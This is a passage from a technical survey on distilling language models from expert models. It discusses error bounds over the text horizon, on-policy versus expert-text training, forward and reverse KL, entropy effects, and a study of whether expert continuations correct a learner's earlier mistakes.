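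Rohatgi and colleagues show that the training data contain enough information to keep C constant, but the estimator that achieves this is impractical to compute. They also modify log loss so that C is at most of order T, apart from logarithmic factors, but this requires the expert's probabilities at each step. In general, no objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those of interactive methods, can do better than order T. For a simple class of models with fixed features, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with T altogether. If there are only two possible tokens, extra computation can lower C from about T to about T/K for any constant K.

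Xu, Yuan and Zhan reach what looks like the opposite conclusion by measuring both sides of the guarantee in forward KL. Let G be a limit on the log-ratio of the expert's to the learner's probability for any token. For a policy class that shares one rule across all steps, they prove that for any a > 0

KL(P^π* ‖ P^π̂) ≤ (1+a) × (the smallest forward KL in Π) + a term of order ((1+a)²/a) × (TG + 1) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

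The approximation factor 1 + a does not depend on the horizon T, which appears only in the second term, and more data can shrink that term. Xu, Yuan and Zhan regard this as an advantage of KL over Hellinger distance. The factor cannot be exactly 1 at this rate, because in some misspecified problems every learner has a constant probability of exceeding the smallest forward KL by at least order T/√n.

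Both results are correct, and the table shows why they do not conflict. B is the closer policy in forward KL, so minimising log loss correctly selects it. The guarantee applies to forward KL, the quantity that training minimises. It is less useful to somebody who cares about the quality of the text, because by Pinsker's inequality a forward KL of 0.1 allows quality to fall by up to 0.22, whereas A can lose only 0.0001. The smallest forward KL in Π also usually grows with T, so the divergence can grow even when the factor in front of it is constant.

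### Training on the learner's own text

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by training the learner on text it wrote itself. The expert supplies its next-token probabilities at every position in that text, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards them, usually by lowering the reverse KL. This resembles DAgger with a language model as the expert. A language model can label any state immediately, which removes DAgger's main practical difficulty of getting expert labels for the states the learner visits.

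The reverse KL between whole texts also averages over the learner's text, but training usually treats the sampled text as fixed and ignores that changing the learner also changes what it will write next. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) that the resulting update is therefore not, in general, the gradient of this KL.

Liu and colleagues prove that leaving out this effect can make training settle on a bad policy. Their example has two tokens per text and two candidate learners. In half of all runs, the prompt is one to which the expert gives a strange first token only once in about 22,000 runs. The poor learner almost always starts with that token, and then continues as the expert would. The good learner starts just as the expert does but would continue badly after the strange token. On the other prompt, the poor learner matches the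 expert exactly and the good one almost does. With one setting of the example's parameters, the average reverse KL in nats is:

| Learner | On its own text | On the poor learner's text |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Good | 0.0009 | 20 |

If training begins with the poor learner, almost all the text it collects from the first prompt contains the strange token. The good learner looks four times worse on this text, because of errors it would almost never have the chance to make. Training therefore keeps the poor learner. Text that would reveal the problem appears about once in a billion runs. The result holds for objectives based on forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and clipped losses. Reusing all earlier text, as in DAgger, does not help.

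The remedy is to weight each loss by how likely the candidate would be to get there. Suppose that policy π_t wrote the text and we want to evaluate a candidate π. At each position, Liu and colleagues multiply the candidate's loss by

min( 1, P^π(text so far) / P^π_t(text so far) ).

The dynamics cancel, so the ratio depends only on the two policies' token probabilities. After the strange token, the good learner's weight is about 0.00005, so its loss of 40 nats there counts as only 0.002 nats. Capping the weight at 1 stops rare text from getting an enormous weight, but it also discards information about text that the candidate would write more often than π_t does. To compensate, the algorithm keeps a score for every candidate and lets those with better scores write more of the text.

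With the whole of the expert's next-token distribution available at each position, the resulting guarantee is

KL(P^π̂ ‖ P^π*) ≤ a constant × B × ( the smallest reverse KL in Π + ln(|Π|/δ)/n ).

Here n is the number of texts, and B is a bound on the reverse KL summed over the positions of a text. For every candidate, the mean of the squared sum must be at most B times the mean of the sum. Liu and colleagues prove that the dependence on B is the best possible. If the reverse KL at each position is at most G, then B = TG meets this condition, so the guarantee may still depend on the horizon. Scoring every candidate is also infeasible for a neural network, and they leave practical versions to future work.

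### Why the expert's text can be enough

Liu and colleagues prove that training on the expert's text alone gives the same guarantee on the learner's errors in its own text. The training loss is the total reverse KL over each text, capped at 1. A low average of this loss on the expert's text implies a low average on the learner's text, up to a constant factor, because policies that rarely differ produce nearly the same texts, and if they differ badly, the capped loss is high on both the expert's and the learner's texts. The best guarantee requires the cap. Without it, a few texts that a good candidate would never produce can dominate the average and rule that candidate out, and the approximation factor grows to about B² instead of B.

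The expert's text can even be better to learn from if the expert reveals only the probability of the token written. If the expert strongly prefers one token out of 1,000, its own text shows which one. A learner that writes a different token finds out only that its choice was unlikely, and may have to try hundreds more before it finds the preferred one. In the worst case, learning from the learner's text takes more data by a factor that can approach the size of the vocabulary.

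For this last comparison, Liu and colleagues assume that each candidate's probability of writing any given text is at most a fixed factor times the expert's. Spencer and colleagues' factor C plays a similar role in robotics. If the learner makes mistakes that the expert never makes, no such factor exists, and the expert's text contains no examples of how to continue after those mistakes.

### Comparing the two sources of text

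Most practical comparisons change the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence at the same time. Piskorz and colleagues varied the two separately, and also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. They trained models with 1 billion parameters to imitate models with 8 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

| | Mean accuracy on the trained tasks |
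|---|---|
| Best setting with the learner's text | 72% |
| Best setting with the expert's text | 73% |
| All settings with forward KL | 71–73% |
| All settings with reverse KL | 35–72% |

The source of the text made almost no difference to the best result. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to the other choices and worked better with the learner's text. The learner's text did improve generalisation to harder versions of the arithmetic task with either KL direction, although the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. These results are roughly what one would expect if exposure bias is mild on familiar problems and grows on unfamiliar ones, but the experiment did not measure exposure bias.

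Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, separate the same two choices and look at the entropy of the learner's predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. They prove that a softmax learner trained to an optimum of the forward KL satisfies

learner's entropy = expert's entropy + remaining forward KL,

with all three averaged per token over the training text. The reason is that, at an optimum, multiplying all the learner's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot reduce the loss. That condition makes the learner's entropy equal to its log loss. If the expert's entropy is 1 nat per token and the learner remains 0.2 nats away, the learner's entropy is 1.2 nats.

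A learner that cannot match the expert is therefore more uncertain than the expert, and gives some probability to tokens that the expert would rarely write. Sampling any of these tokens can lead to text unlike the expert's. Reverse KL usually lowers the learner's entropy instead. Zucchet and Linderman find that models trained by on-policy distillation have low entropy because of this choice of divergence, not because they are trained on their own text.

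### What the expert does after a mistake

In the road example, the expert's label for every step in the ditch is "return", but when a language model writes text, the expert's label is not guaranteed to correct an earlier error. If the text already contains a wrong step, the expert's most probable continuation may build on it. A learner that copies this continuation gets closer to the expert but not to the right answer.

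In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by training mainly on mathematics problems that the learner often failed. They selected 904 problems on which a model with 1.7 billion parameters had an accuracy of at most 75%, and used a model with 4 billion parameters as the expert. The divergence from the expert fell throughout training, but average accuracy on a separate competition test also fell. Accuracy declined in all eight configurations that they counted, across different training methods. If each were equally likely to go up or down, all eight would move in the same direction with probability 0.0078.

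The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The main test has only 30 problems, and the untrained learner scored 46.7%, 40% and 40% in three runs. Three repeats of one training configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20 and 0 percentage points. At least five of the eight comparisons use the same learner and the same test, so a baseline score that was high by chance would make all of them look worse.

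The same training program improved a learner with 0.5 billion parameters in an easier setting, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, so a fault in the program is unlikely. But the two settings differ in both their models and the difficulty of their problems, so the contrast does not prove that wrong beginnings caused the decline. Yang and colleagues propose comparing learners of different ability on matched problems to separate these explanations.
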